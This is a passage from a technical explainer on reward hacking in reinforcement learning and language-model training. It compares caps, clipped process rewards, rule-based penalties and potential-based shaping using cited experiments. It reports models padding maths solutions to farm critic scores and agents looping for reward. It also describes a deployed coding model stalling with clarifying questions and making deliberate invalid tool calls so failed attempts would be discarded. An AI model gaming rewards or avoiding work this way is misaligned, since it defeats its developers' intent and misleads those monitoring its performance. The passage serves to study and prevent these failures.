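A per-step cap limits the size of each reward but not the number of rewards, so the agent can still collect more by circling than by finishing. By the earlier condition, G < rγ/(1 − γ), finishing is the better choice only if the cap is below about 0.0101. Per-step caps are more useful against a critic that occasionally returns an enormous score.

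An episode cap removes most of the value of endless circling, but the agent may still collect all the reward the cap allows before it finishes. With a cap of 2, its best plan is to circle until it steps onto the goal at step 20, for a return of about 2.65. Each step of delay adds 0.1 in reward and loses only about 0.01 to discounting. A tighter cap prevents the delay but can end the guidance too soon. A cap of 0.5 fits a five-step route exactly, but on a 30-step route the critic's reward runs out after the first five steps.

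With a shifted cap, approved steps earn nothing, however many the agent takes. This holds in the corridor for any η up to 0.1, whereas a time penalty of 0.05 left circling with a return of 5. The shifted cap also works when the critic scores the loop higher than the route. When the loop earned 0.2 per step and the route 0.1, no time penalty worked from 30 steps away. A shifted cap with η = 0.1 gives both of them zero, so only the task reward separates them. But if η is above the score of an honest step, the agent again has an incentive to quit. At η = 0.15, each step along the route earns −0.05, and an agent 30 steps from the goal does better by giving up.

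None of these operations corrects the judge's mistaken verdicts. If a judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to rejected ones, a shifted cap with η = 1 turns those scores into 0 and −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so every advantage stays the same, and a brace that the judge wrongly accepts still gets the same advantage as a correct solution.

### The Clip mechanism

Gao and colleagues applied a shifted cap, which they call Clip, to the process reward model that had led their language model to pad its solutions. They kept the reward of 5 for a correct answer, so no solution could earn more than 5 in total. The table gives accuracy on MATH when the model always writes its most probable next token and when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

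| Reward during training | Most probable tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |

Clip removed the damage. In the first setting, the model trained with Clip solved 30.30% of the 5,000 test problems, 14 fewer than with the correctness reward alone. With random sampling, it scored 1.35 percentage points higher than with the correctness reward alone. That may be a real gain, but the comparison gives only one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs.

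The mechanism explains why the repair works and why it helps only a little. With η = 0.85, for example, a step like "ready", which scored 0.12, would receive a penalty of 0.73 each time. In Gao and colleagues' tests on ready-made solutions, the return fell further as the padding grew longer. An empty opening such as "Understand pattern.", which scored 0.98, would receive no penalty and no reward. If a policy keeps every step above η, the critic therefore contributes zero to every solution, and the policy learns only from the correctness reward.

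### Choosing the threshold

Gao and colleagues say a suitable η gives most steps a reward of 0 and only low-scoring steps a negative reward. They don't report the value they used, which matters because η can be set too high or too low.

If η is too low, the critic has no effect. At η = 0.1, even "ready" is not penalized, and at η = 0 no step can be. If η is too high, Clip becomes a length penalty. For example, if η is 0.95 and each step of a sound 20-step solution scores 0.85, the solution loses 0.1 per step, or 2 in total. With a reward of 5 for a correct answer, attempting it has a positive expected reward only if the chance of success is above 40%.

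A single η may also affect easy and hard problems differently. Gao and colleagues' grader learned to predict whether a second model could still reach the correct answer from each step. On a hard problem, the second model's chance of success can be low even after a good step, so the same η could punish most honest attempts on hard problems while rarely applying on easy ones.

The threshold also removes the distinction between adequate and excellent steps. At η = 0.85, steps that score 0.86 and 0.99 both receive 0, so the critic can only discourage bad steps.

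### When doing nothing costs least

If a critic can only subtract reward, the agent can't increase its total reward from the critic by taking more steps, whatever the discount factor or episode length. Mistaken approval also becomes less attractive in one respect, because a step the critic wrongly approves earns zero reward no matter how often the agent repeats it.

The main argument against a critic that only punishes comes from the same arithmetic. The most an agent can get from such a critic is zero, and the surest way to get it is to do nothing. Wrong penalties also add up, just as wrong approvals did. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 5% of good steps and subtracts 0.5 each time. A flawless 100-step solution then loses 2.5 on average, which is more than a task reward of 1 can offset.

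A floor under the total reward can remove this incentive. In the single-problem experiment by Clay and colleagues, the LLM judge also checked for looping, because models tend to repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Looping lowered a wrong answer's reward by 0.3, and leaving out the required answer format lowered the reward by 0.5. But the total could not fall below 0, the reward for an empty answer, so trying was never worse than giving up. The drawback is that the floor also removes the penalty for rambling when an answer has earned no partial credit.

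Designers can also limit the size of each punishment. *LongR* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to reason over long texts, uses a reward with a maximum of 1 and no minimum. It reports that cutting off punishments at −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains on all five subsets. The cutoff protects against extreme punishments, but it doesn't stop small ones from adding up.

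### Always-negative rewards in imitation learning

The reward log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action is the expert's, is never positive. If an agent imitates the expert perfectly, the discriminator can't distinguish the two, so D is 1/2 and the reward at every step is about −0.69. Over a 30-step route to a goal, with γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about −18.

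Suppose the agent can end the episode immediately by stepping into lava, and the discriminator gives this move a 1% chance of being the expert's. The agent receives a penalty of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and no further penalties. Even if the discriminator lowers the chance to one in a million, the penalty rises only to 13.8, which is still less than the total penalty for the route.

In practice, the discriminator keeps training as the agent changes. If the agent always jumps into the lava, the expert's remaining steps become easy to recognise, D on those steps rises towards 1, and the penalty for them falls towards zero. This should lead the agent back to the expert's path, and it may be why log D did better than the calculation suggests in the grid-world tests of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. The table compares log D with two proposed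 corrections, each tested in 60 attempts per task.

| Task | log D | Learned reward after the end | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Key and locked door | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Red door among four | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Red door, then blue door | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Room with lava | 85% | 76% | 97% |

The learned reward after the end is a proposal by Kostrikov and colleagues. By default an agent earns nothing once an episode ends, which is why it rushes towards the end under log D and avoids it under −log(1 − D). Kostrikov and colleagues instead have the agent enter an "absorbing state", which it can never leave. The discriminator sees this state in the expert's recordings as well as the agent's and learns to score it like any other. If that score is rₐ, the return from the last step becomes

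reward for the last step + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

For an agent that imitates perfectly, D is 1/2 in the absorbing state too. Under log D, the agent then receives −0.69 per step whether it has finished or is still going, so it gains nothing by ending the episode early. The correction also works against the opposite bias, toward prolonging the episode. In two simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing state and a reward that could be positive or negative, it quickly learned to imitate them.

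The weakness is that every ending leads to the same absorbing state. The agent reaches it whether it opens the right door or a wrong one, which probably explains the 26% on the four-door task. But the comparison may be unfair to the method, because the researchers tested their own version of it with a different learning algorithm.

The neutral reward in the last column is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Consider an error-free discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. One step from the goal, an agent that alternates forever between wrong moves and corrections gets

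−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about −0.5R, while finishing is worth R. With the always-positive reward, the same loop was worth almost 50R. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than finishing, because the reward for the final step is then −R instead of R.

This argument assumes that the discriminator is already accurate, but early in training an accurate discriminator can be unhelpful. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so nearly all its rewards are negative at first and it learns to end episodes early. Wang's comparison on simulated robots supports them. On a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level, agents trained with the neutral reward scored between −0.004 and 0.014 on three tasks in which a fall ends the episode, and 0.32 on a fourth. The same reward did well on the fourth task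 with a different learning algorithm, so the reward formula was not the only cause of the low score there.

Wang concludes that the incentive to end episodes early is much more common than the incentive to loop, but the choice of tasks limits how general that conclusion is. In four of the six tasks, the robot mainly has to stay upright, and in the other two, nothing it does can end the episode. Loops do harm when reaching a goal ends the episode, which can happen in only one of the six tasks, where a two-legged walker can reach the far end of its course.

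### Penalties from fixed rules

Punishment can be more reliable when a program can check the offence. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *RLVP* that, in the settings where language-model agents work, bad moves are easy to detect but progress is hard to verify. Software can easily tell that an agent deleted a database or called a customer outside business hours, but it is much harder to establish whether a phone call brought a billing dispute closer to a solution.

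Their method keeps the outcome reward and adds a second reward for individual actions. Fixed rules subtract λ from the reward for any action that breaks one of them, and add β for an action that meets a requirement, such as checking a precondition before acting. The method normalises the two rewards separately so that neither outweighs the other.

The main test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer shell. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward.

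| Measure | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and rule-based penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Harmful actions fell by more than 80%, and not because the agent became passive. The difference in success between the two conditions was smaller than the variation between runs. But success was so low in both that the test can't show how much the penalties would reduce the success of a capable agent, which would succeed more often without them.

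Penalties without an outcome reward failed badly in a different experiment. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When the only reward was a penalty for steps that produced errors, success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors, which they call the "inaction trap". Adding credit for progress to the penalty rescued one run completely, but the other two still collapsed. Signals without any penalty kept working in every run.

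GRPO makes the trap more likely on difficult tasks, because when every attempt in a group fails, only the penalties tell them apart, and the attempt that did least may look best. Li and Shi give four design rules to avoid this:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, since an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
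3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding good action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the good action, if necessary by including a few demonstrations, and choose a target that it can't fake.

The third rule's credit is a positive reward for individual steps, so it can bring back repeated approval. In a test on software repair, an 8-billion-parameter model earned credit for running tests and making edits. Productive actions rose from about 1.5 per episode to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, yet the model fixed essentially no bugs, which looks a lot like collecting approval. Li and Shi read the increase as better engineering discipline, and penalised habits such as repeating failed commands did become rarer. They also acknowledge that part of the increase follows directly from the credit.

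The effect of penalties also depends on the rules behind them. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as confirming before acting made the agent stop taking risky actions altogether within a few rounds of training. Rules drawn from the airline's own policies prevented this but did no better than the outcome reward alone.

These results come from fixed rules, so they don't show that a learned critic can punish safely. Li and Shi tested that by having the model judge its own rule violations in a customer-service task. The judge caught every violation, and about 94% of its flags were correct. But agents trained on its penalties never succeeded and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the fixed rules. Li and Shi attribute this to the 6% of flags that were wrong. A frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way, which rules out drift in the judge during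 training but doesn't establish that the wrong flags were the cause. The fixed rules were also less dependable here than Li and Shi suggest. Average success was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

Li has a commercial interest in the approach because Li's employer, Pine AI, sells an agent for phone calls and customer service. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two authors' direction.

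### Avoiding punishment in a deployed product

The inaction trap has also appeared in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't get a bad score for code it hadn't written. Asking a question is sometimes right, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have kept falling steeply if the developers hadn't noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

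In another case, the training system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Both exploits relied on an exit that carried no penalty, much like quitting to avoid a time penalty, although neither looked like quitting.

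### Punishing what a preference model overrates

A critic that only punishes can also act on mistaken approval, provided it recognises the mistake. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, let one language model correct the scores of a preference model during training:

reward = preference score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

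Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to reward and describes at most one new habit. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list of penalized habits. A habit is dropped from the list when none of the sampled answers shows it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. They measured quality with separate benchmarks.

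| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average near the end | Preference score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, preference model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, quality peaked higher and then fell much less. One weakness of the counselling result is that the same model graded the benchmark and wrote the penalties, so both may reflect the same preferences. A different grader confirmed the decline under the preference model alone.

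The inaction trap is less of a danger here, because the model must reply to every prompt and the preference model still rewards good replies. But penalties come late, because they can only cover habits that have already appeared in several answers. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until a penalty covered that habit.

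## When does potential-based shaping remove the incentive?

Caps and penalties limit how much a critic can pay for a good step. Potential-based shaping pays for the change in the critic's score instead. If Φ(s) is the score of state s, a step from s to s′ earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose two neighbouring states score 0.6 and 0.8, and γ is 0.99. Stepping up earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.192, and stepping down costs 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.206. An agent that starts in the higher state, steps down and comes back therefore gets

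−0.206 + 0.99 × 0.192 ≈ −0.016

A critic that paid out the scores themselves would have given about 1.39 for the same trip.

It's easy to leave γ out of the formula and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. Stepping up then adds 0.2 and stepping back subtracts 0.2, but the penalty comes one step later, so the agent discounts it to 0.198 and gains 0.002 from each trip up and back. With the correct formula, waiting in a state that scores 0.8 subtracts 0.008 per step, and if the agent waits forever, these discounted penalties add up to the whole 0.8. Without γ, waiting has no penalty, so the agent keeps the reward it received for reaching that state.

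### The theorem and its proof

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward doesn't change which policies are best. Every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. The quickest way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

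The sum telescopes. The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away, the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away, and so on. Only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change its starting state, s₀. If the episode never ends and the scores are bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designers set the final potential to zero. In both cases, every policy's return falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking stays the same. The argument also works from any later state and applies to all policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

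In the corridor, circling forever now returns −Φ(s₀) and walking the five steps to the goal returns 0.96 − Φ(s₀). Finishing therefore returns 0.96 more than circling, whatever scores the critic gives. This holds even for negative scores, where a single loop earns some reward. If the higher state in the first example scored −0.8, the round trip would gain 0.016, but finishing from there would immediately gain 0.8 because the potential would rise from −0.8 to zero.

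The form is also necessary if a shaping reward must be safe in every environment. For any shaping reward that can't be written as F, there is some environment, defined by its transitions and task reward, in which a policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is not optimal for the task alone. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore has no other safe choice. In a particular environment, other shaping rewards can also be safe, the simplest being a bonus too small to change any decision. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that safe alternatives to F exist in every non-trivial environment.

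The theorem allows any potential, but some help much more than others. The ideal potential is the best return available from each state. In the corridor, this is 1 for the state next to the goal, 0.99 for the state before it, and so on. Each step towards the goal, including the last, then earns zero, and every other step earns less than zero. The agent could find the best route by looking only one step ahead. Nobody knows these values in advance, so Ng and colleagues suggest approximating them. In their grid world, a move succeeded 80% of the time, so they estimated the total penalty for reaching the goal as the distance divided by 0.8.

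### Why the potential must end at zero

If the potential isn't zero at the end of an episode, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) stays in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to stop. Suppose a room has two exits at the same distance. The goal has a task reward of 1, and the critic assigns it a potential of 0.3. The other exit is a trapdoor with no task reward, but the critic mistakenly assigns it a potential of 1.5. Ignoring discounting, the goal is worth 1.3 and the trapdoor 1.5, so the agent chooses the trapdoor. If the final potential is set to zero, the step through the trapdoor cancels the shaping reward the agent had accumulated, and the goal is worth 1 and the trapdoor 0.

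In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues credit this correction to Grzes (2017) and note that it must cover every way an episode can end. Otherwise, an agent that runs out of time in a high-potential state would keep the shaping reward for reaching it.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) states the result for a policy that controls the software around a language model. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, the shaped objective equals the task objective minus the average starting potential. Its experiments don't test shaping, because they set every potential to zero and reward only the final outcome.

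For language models, the requirement has an awkward consequence. At γ = 1, the shaping rewards for an answer add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. If GRPO gives each answer a single total, subtracting the group average removes this constant, and the critic has no effect. If the algorithm instead credits each step with all the reward from that step onwards, the credit is

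correctness − Φ(text before the step)

The critic's score is now a baseline, so it can make learning less noisy but can't favor one next step over another. Potential-based shaping is more useful for algorithms that estimate returns from a few steps at a time, because they can use a change in the score before the final result arrives.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem doesn't help without a task reward, and if the task reward is mistaken, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake. In the NetHack task, the check accepted a hallucinated Oracle, so that trick would have been optimal with or without a potential-based bonus.

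The theorem also doesn't cover the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. After each step, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Wiewiora compared two learners:

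- The first receives potential-based shaping rewards and starts with ordinary estimates.
- The second receives no shaping rewards, but its starting estimates for each state are higher by Φ(s).

Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that instead starts with Φ(s) added to its value estimates. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is equal for all the actions in a state, so nearly all the usual ways of choosing an action give the same choice for both. Wiewiora therefore recommends adding Φ(s) to the initial table of estimates instead of using a shaping reward.

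A bad critic still misleads the agent under potential-based shaping. If it gives a score of 0.5 to a worthless dead end that finishes the episode, the agent starts out expecting 0.5 there. If each visit corrects a tenth of the error, the estimate takes about 22 visits to fall to 0.05. Scores that are too low can be worse, because an agent that expects little from a state has no reason to visit it and discover the error. Wiewiora cites earlier results that learning to reach a goal can take exponentially long when the starting estimates are too low. In deterministic environments, starting estimates that are too high keep the time to find the goal polynomial in the number of states and actions.

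A mistaken potential is a temporary problem when there are few states and the agent visits each one many times. The problem may last much longer in a large environment, where training stops long before the agent has corrected every error the potential introduced.

### Potentials from a language model's rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used language models to supply the potential. Their method has three steps:

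1. A language model reads descriptions of two consecutive states and picks the one closer to completing the task.
2. A small network learns to give each state a score that predicts these choices, with the same loss as a preference model.
3. The agent's reward for a step is the new state's score minus the old state's score.

When the reward is the difference between two states' scores, the agent gets little or no reward for a step between states that the language model can't rank consistently. If the model picks one state over the other in a share c of repeated queries, the loss for that pair alone is lowest when their scores differ by ln(c/(1 − c)). That difference is 2.2 if the model picks the same state 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60%, and zero at 50%.

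The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs of states from each of three grid worlds. In the first, the agent walks to a goal. In the others, one or two locked doors block its path.

| Language model | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With the two better models, agents trained on score differences learned faster and ended with higher rewards than agents trained on the scores themselves. When either of the weaker models was queried only once per pair, no agent learned to get through the locked doors. Repeated queries can help. In a test with artificial rankings that were right only 60% of the time, asking ten times raised the average return on the two-lock task from zero to nearly the maximum.

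That test favoured the method because the errors were random and averaged out. If a language model makes the same mistake every time, its answers look certain, and asking again doesn't help. On a simulated hopping robot, the prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states. The weaker models encouraged the robot to go faster when it only needed to move forward without falling. Agents trained on differences between these models' scores did worse than agents trained on the raw scores.

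The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this method because the formula leaves out γ and, more importantly, the agents learn without a task reward. Ignoring discounting, the differences add up to the final state's score minus the starting state's score, so the agent is rewarded for finishing in a state that the critic scores highly. Setting the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, would leave the agent with nothing to maximize. The scoring network replaces the task reward, so if it rates some other state above the goal, the agent does better by going there and waiting.

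Lin and colleagues suggest that discounting can replace the per-step penalties that raw scores need. But their main experiments used a constant per-step penalty in every environment except one, which had a penalty on the robot's motor force. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same method, Lin (2025) calls a step penalty "essential" because agents exploit both kinds of reward without one. This is probably because the formula doesn't penalize waiting. Lin also found that score differences worked over a wider range of penalties than raw scores did. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since with score differences the penalty only has to outweigh a small gain from delay, while with raw scores it has to outweigh a full reward at every step.

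### Taking the bonus back after success

A critic that recognises completed subtasks can reward them immediately and subtract the rewards later. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" in a grid world. One classifier detects when the agent has finished a simple instruction, such as going to the red ball. Another learns from successful attempts which simple instructions are relevant to the main one. The agent gets a bonus λ for completing each relevant instruction, at most once per episode.

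If the attempt succeeds, the last step's reward becomes

task reward − (sum of λγ^(t−N) over the steps t that earned a bonus)

Here N is the last step. The factor γ^(t−N) is greater than 1 and offsets the extra discounting of the deduction, which comes later than the bonus, so a successful attempt has exactly the same return as it would without any bonuses. The agent gains nothing by taking detours for extra approval, even if the classifier approves them by mistake.

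Failed attempts keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues could have reclaimed those too, but early in training almost every attempt fails, and the agent would have had little to learn from. To keep failure from being more attractive than success, they limit the size of the bonus:

λ < (discounted reward for the slowest possible success) / (number of simple instructions)

In one of Mirchandani and colleagues' tasks, an episode lasts at most 128 steps, there are 36 simple instructions, and success earns a reward between 2 and 20, depending on speed. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the bonus would be about 0.015. A bonus that small may be too weak to guide the agent, so they use what they know about the task, such as how long it normally takes, to justify a larger one.

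In most of the six environments, the method needed fewer attempts to learn than training without bonuses. It made no difference in one environment where the simple instructions were almost as hard as the main task, and little difference in one with over 1.5 million possible instructions. Each comparison used three runs. The detector needed 15,000 positive and negative examples for each simple instruction.

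The limit on λ is based on comparing one successful attempt with one failed attempt. It doesn't cover tasks in which even the best policy usually fails. In those tasks, an agent could expect more reward from collecting every bonus and then failing than from trying for a small chance of success.

### Novelty bonuses with a later deduction

A novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen before, so it isn't a fixed function of the state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al.) extends the theorem to such bonuses, provided they don't depend on the agent's future actions. Its first method, PBIM, gives the bonus as usual until the last step, then deducts the total, adjusted for discounting. At any point in the episode, the bonuses already collected will be deducted and any new ones will cancel out, so the agent's later actions can't change its net gain from novelty.

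The deduction comes at the end of the episode on purpose. A learner takes a long time to connect it with a bonus hundreds of steps earlier, and until then the bonus can still guide exploration. A variant first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. Otherwise the last step always brings a large negative reward, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal.

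Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) lets designers choose when to deduct the bonuses. One version deducts each bonus D steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. If D = 0, the deduction cancels the bonus immediately, and if D is very large, the method is the same as PBIM.

Both methods were tested on a task in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for the nth visit to a place in an episode was 0.025/n, and γ was 0.995. When the agent is one step from the goal, waiting a step reduces the discounted goal reward by 0.005, so the agent earns more by waiting on a square until it has spent about four steps there.

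| Bonus | Training steps needed | Steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | 635 |
| Plain novelty bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never learned | 635 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, average subtracted | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

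With the plain bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but also to take longer than necessary, and GRM removed most of this delay. With PBIM, when the average was not subtracted, the agent did no better than with no bonus, even though the same theorem applies.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports worse results in Montezuma's Revenge, where it compares plain RND with an RND bonus converted by each method. PBIM agents never earned any task reward. PBIM has to divide its final deduction by γ^(N−1) to cancel bonuses from the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, in an episode of 1,000 steps, bonuses worth 1 at the start would require a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. GRM with D = 1, the best value found, avoids such a large deduction but still scored significantly lower than plain RND.

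They also tried a method by Behboudian and colleagues that gradually reduces the weight of the bonus to zero. It did well at first, but its score dropped as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. The agents apparently still needed the bonus to find rewards. A guarantee about the best possible policy doesn't help much when an agent is far from that policy, and in this game the plain bonus was more useful even though it has no guarantee.

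The same researchers' alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse a preference based on the task reward. Separate value networks estimate the future task reward and the future novelty bonuses. Suppose an action is worse than the policy's average by 0.1 in task reward but better by 0.3 in novelty. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.2 to keep the action unattractive. If the novelty advantage were only 0.05, ADOPS would change nothing. If an action is good for the task but its low novelty would make it unattractive, ADOPS raises the bonus.

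All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than plain RND, but the difference was statistically significant only for the version that phases in the corrections as the value estimates improve. The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles on a policy with no better neighbour. Neither assumption is safe in a game where the agent may leave most of the map unexplored, so the evidence for ADOPS is mainly its scores in this one game.

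### What the Delta mechanism does

Subtracting neighbouring scores also looks like a natural cure for padded maths solutions. Gao and colleagues tried it under the name Delta. If rₖ is the process reward model's score for step k of a solution with K steps, the new rewards are

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-last
- rₖ for the second-last step
- 0 for the last step, where the correctness reward is supposed to be enough

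The credit for step k is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. It telescopes:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + r_K₋₁ = rₖ

So every step except the last gets its own score plus the reward for correctness. The whole solution gets the first step's score plus the reward for correctness, which is at most 6 in these experiments. The padded solution about the number sequence had earned 146.42 from raw scores.

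This resembles potential-based shaping, but the subtraction goes in the other direction. Potential-based shaping would compare each step with the one before it, rₖ − rₖ₋₁, and the critic's contribution to the credit for step k would be −rₖ₋₁, which is already fixed when the model writes that step. Under Delta, the contribution is rₖ, which depends on what the model writes. The critic's part of the training is short-sighted, as it was for Knox and Stone's agents at γ = 0, while correctness still counts in full for every step.

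Short-sighted credit can't accumulate over a long solution, but it has two weaknesses. An empty step with a score of 0.98 still gets more credit than a useful step with a score of 0.7. The model also gains by delaying its final step. If it finishes now, the step gets credit only for correctness, but if it writes "Understand pattern." first, that step gets credit for correctness plus 0.98. The extra step doesn't raise the solution's total reward, because it lowers the previous step's reward by 0.98. But the algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that step onward, so this reduction doesn't count against the extra step.

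Applying the Clip mechanism first should fix the second weakness, because clipped scores are never positive, so an extra step can no longer earn more than finishing. Delta then stops the penalties from adding up over a long solution.

| Reward during training | MATH, most probable tokens | MATH, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
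| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

In the first column, Delta solved five more of the 5,000 problems than the correctness reward alone, and the combination solved 43 more. One run per method can't establish differences this small. Ten further comparisons on MATH, covering five other models and both ways of choosing tokens, provide better evidence for the combination. It beat the correctness reward in nine of them, by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, and lost by 0.4 points in the other, which used Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

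### Testing the fixes on stored solutions

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) compares Delta with versions of GRM and ADOPS adapted to language models. It uses VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, in which each reasoning step has a label of 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, it adds each solution's step rewards to its reward for correctness and finds the solution with the highest total. A false positive is a wrong solution with the highest total, and a false negative is a correct solution whose total is below the highest.

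| Step rewards | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all solutions. The 44.8% overstates the problem with raw labels, because a correct solution counts as a false negative even if a longer correct solution outscores it. The false positives are more direct evidence of the problem. Only 10.6% of solutions had the highest total for their question under raw labels, and about three in ten of those were wrong.

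Delta nearly eliminates the false negatives but has more false positives. Its total depends on the label of the first line, so a wrong solution with a good opening can score higher than a correct one with a poor opening. Some of the false positives may also come from questions with no correct solution in the dataset, where a wrong solution has to rank first and preferring it does no harm to the task.

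The perfect score for GRM follows from its definition. The adapted version subtracts the solution's average step reward from every step:

new reward = step reward − average step reward in the solution

The shaping rewards always add up to zero, so each solution's total is just its reward for correctness. No dataset could therefore have produced a case where an incorrect solution had a higher total than a correct one. The adapted ADOPS also uses the known correctness of each solution, adjusting the shaping rewards until correct solutions have higher totals than incorrect ones.

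The comparison uses totals for finished solutions, and Forbes and colleagues report no training run, so GRM's effect in training remains an open question. If the training algorithm gives every token the solution's total, the critic has no influence, and the result should be the same as training on correctness alone. If it credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, padding can increase the reward again. Suppose a model has written ten steps that average 0.5 and then writes ten more that score 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the later steps receive 0.2 each, or 2 in total. If it writes thirty more steps at 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.8, and the later steps receive 0.1 each, or 3 in total. The first ten steps lose the same amount, but as with Delta, the algorithm doesn't count that loss against the later steps, which caused it.

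## What can be done when the critic's verdict is the only reward?

Potential-based shaping can't help when a judge or preference model supplies the whole reward, because there is no separate task reward to protect. If the judge gives a response consisting of a single brace the same score as a correct solution, the two still score equally after shaping.

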